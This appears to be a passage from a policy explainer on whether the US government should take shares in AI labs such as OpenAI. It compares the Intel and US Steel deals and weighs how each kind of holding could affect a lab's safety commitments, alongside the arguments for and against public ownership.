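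The government has no seat on Intel's board and no special right to information, and it must generally vote its shares as the board recommends. It also received a warrant, an option to buy another 5% of the company at $20 a share. It can use the warrant only if Intel's stake in its own chip-manufacturing business falls below 51%, which discourages Intel from selling the factories.

Under its formal terms, the holding is close to passive. But two weeks before the deal, Trump publicly demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign. Tan then met Trump at the White House and kept his job. The government had more influence over Intel through its grants, its export policy and the president's public comments than through its 9.9% of the votes.

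The investment has also been profitable. Axios reported in July 2026 that Intel's shares had risen nearly 400% since the deal, although other chip stocks had also risen.

### What each kind of holding could do to a safety commitment

Suppose OpenAI has a firm rule against directing autonomous weapons, and the government, now a shareholder, wants OpenAI to drop it. The table shows what the government could do with each kind of holding.

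| Holding | Formal rights | Power over the weapons rule |
|---|---|---|
| Shares in citizens' own accounts | Citizens own the shares, and a manager may vote for them | None, unless officials direct the manager |
| Passive stake on Intel's terms | The government votes with the board | None, because it has to support the directors |
| 5% with ordinary votes | The government votes as it likes | Very little, because the OpenAI Foundation appoints the directors |
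| Golden share on US Steel's terms | The government can veto listed decisions | Depends on the list |
| 50% with votes and board seats | A public fund helps to choose the board | Potentially decisive, if the law also overrides the Foundation's right to appoint directors |

A golden share is the hardest to judge because a veto can stop a company from acting but cannot easily make it act. None of the US Steel vetoes would force a lab to accept a military use. But if the government could also veto a decision to stop supplying it, officials could keep a lab in a contract after the lab had objected to how the military was using its model. Officials could also use a veto over one decision to influence another. If OpenAI needed consent to build a data centre abroad, for example, they could delay it until the company became more flexible about weapons.

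The same device could protect a safety commitment. A lab could give the government a veto over any weakening of its release policy, and investors could not then remove the policy without the government's approval. But this would not protect the policy from the government, which could waive its veto. To protect the policy from both, the lab would need to also require the consent of a second body, such as a nonprofit or independent trustees.

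The government could not obtain a golden share in OpenAI the way it did in US Steel, because no foreign company is buying OpenAI. Nor has OpenAI received large CHIPS Act grants that officials could turn into shares. OpenAI would have to offer the rights itself, or Congress would have to require them. A lab that makes the offer itself can at least propose passive terms, but it would have less bargaining power if it were waiting for the same officials to clear its next model.

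### The case for public ownership

If AI makes a few companies very valuable while people lose work, a public stake would spread some of the gains. Anthropic has supported a related idea, calling in a recent paper for universal capital accounts, with priority for people whose jobs are most exposed to AI. Supporting these accounts does not commit Anthropic to giving the government shares in the company.

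OpenAI's proposed stake of $42.6 billion comes to only roughly $125 for every American, which they would get in shares, not cash. The stake could grow in value, but OpenAI has projected that it will lose $44 billion between 2023 and 2029, according to a report that Lichtenberg cited. A blogger argued in *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success* that 5% is either based on hype or far too little to cover the damage AI could do. Taxes could raise money for the same purpose without making the government a shareholder. Axios mentioned proposals to tax AI companies' income or every token, the small unit of text by which labs measure and price the use of their models.

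Supporters also see ownership as a form of accountability. Sanders's version would give the public votes and seats on boards that now answer to founders, investors or self-selecting trustees. Public directors could see internal evidence of danger and object before a release, which an outside regulator might not be able to do in time. This argument hardly applies to a passive 5% stake. Altman wrote in July that "citizens and their elected representatives must make the rules", but they can do that by passing laws, whether or not the government owns shares.

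### The case against a regulator with shares

A government that owned part of OpenAI would have a financial interest in decisions about OpenAI's models. If officials delayed a risky release and the company lost a tenth of its value, the public would lose about $4 billion on paper. To avoid such a loss, officials might approve a model that they would otherwise have held back. This conflict would worry safety advocates most, because only the government can legally order a company to hold back a model.

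This effect may be small, because $4 billion is tiny beside federal spending of about $7 trillion a year, and the officials who test models would not personally receive any of it. Political credit may matter more, since an administration that had put OpenAI shares into millions of children's accounts would not want to explain a sudden fall in their value shortly before an election.

Ownership could also distort competition. If the government had shares in OpenAI but not in Anthropic, it would gain when Anthropic's customers switched to OpenAI, and any new restriction on Anthropic would look suspect. David Sherman of the computing company io.net told Axios that a stake would amount to a "government stamp of approval" for one company. Equal stakes in all the leading labs would reduce that problem but would give officials a reason to protect those labs from newcomers.

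David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, objected to Sanders's plan on different grounds, arguing that nationalising AI would speed up a merger of corporate and government power and could end in a Chinese-style social credit system. His warning applies more to a half-share with board seats than to a few percent without votes. But even a small stake would give officials another reason to call a lab's managers, who would have more reason to listen. A lab that had given the government 5% of its shares to improve relations would probably find it awkward to refuse the next request.
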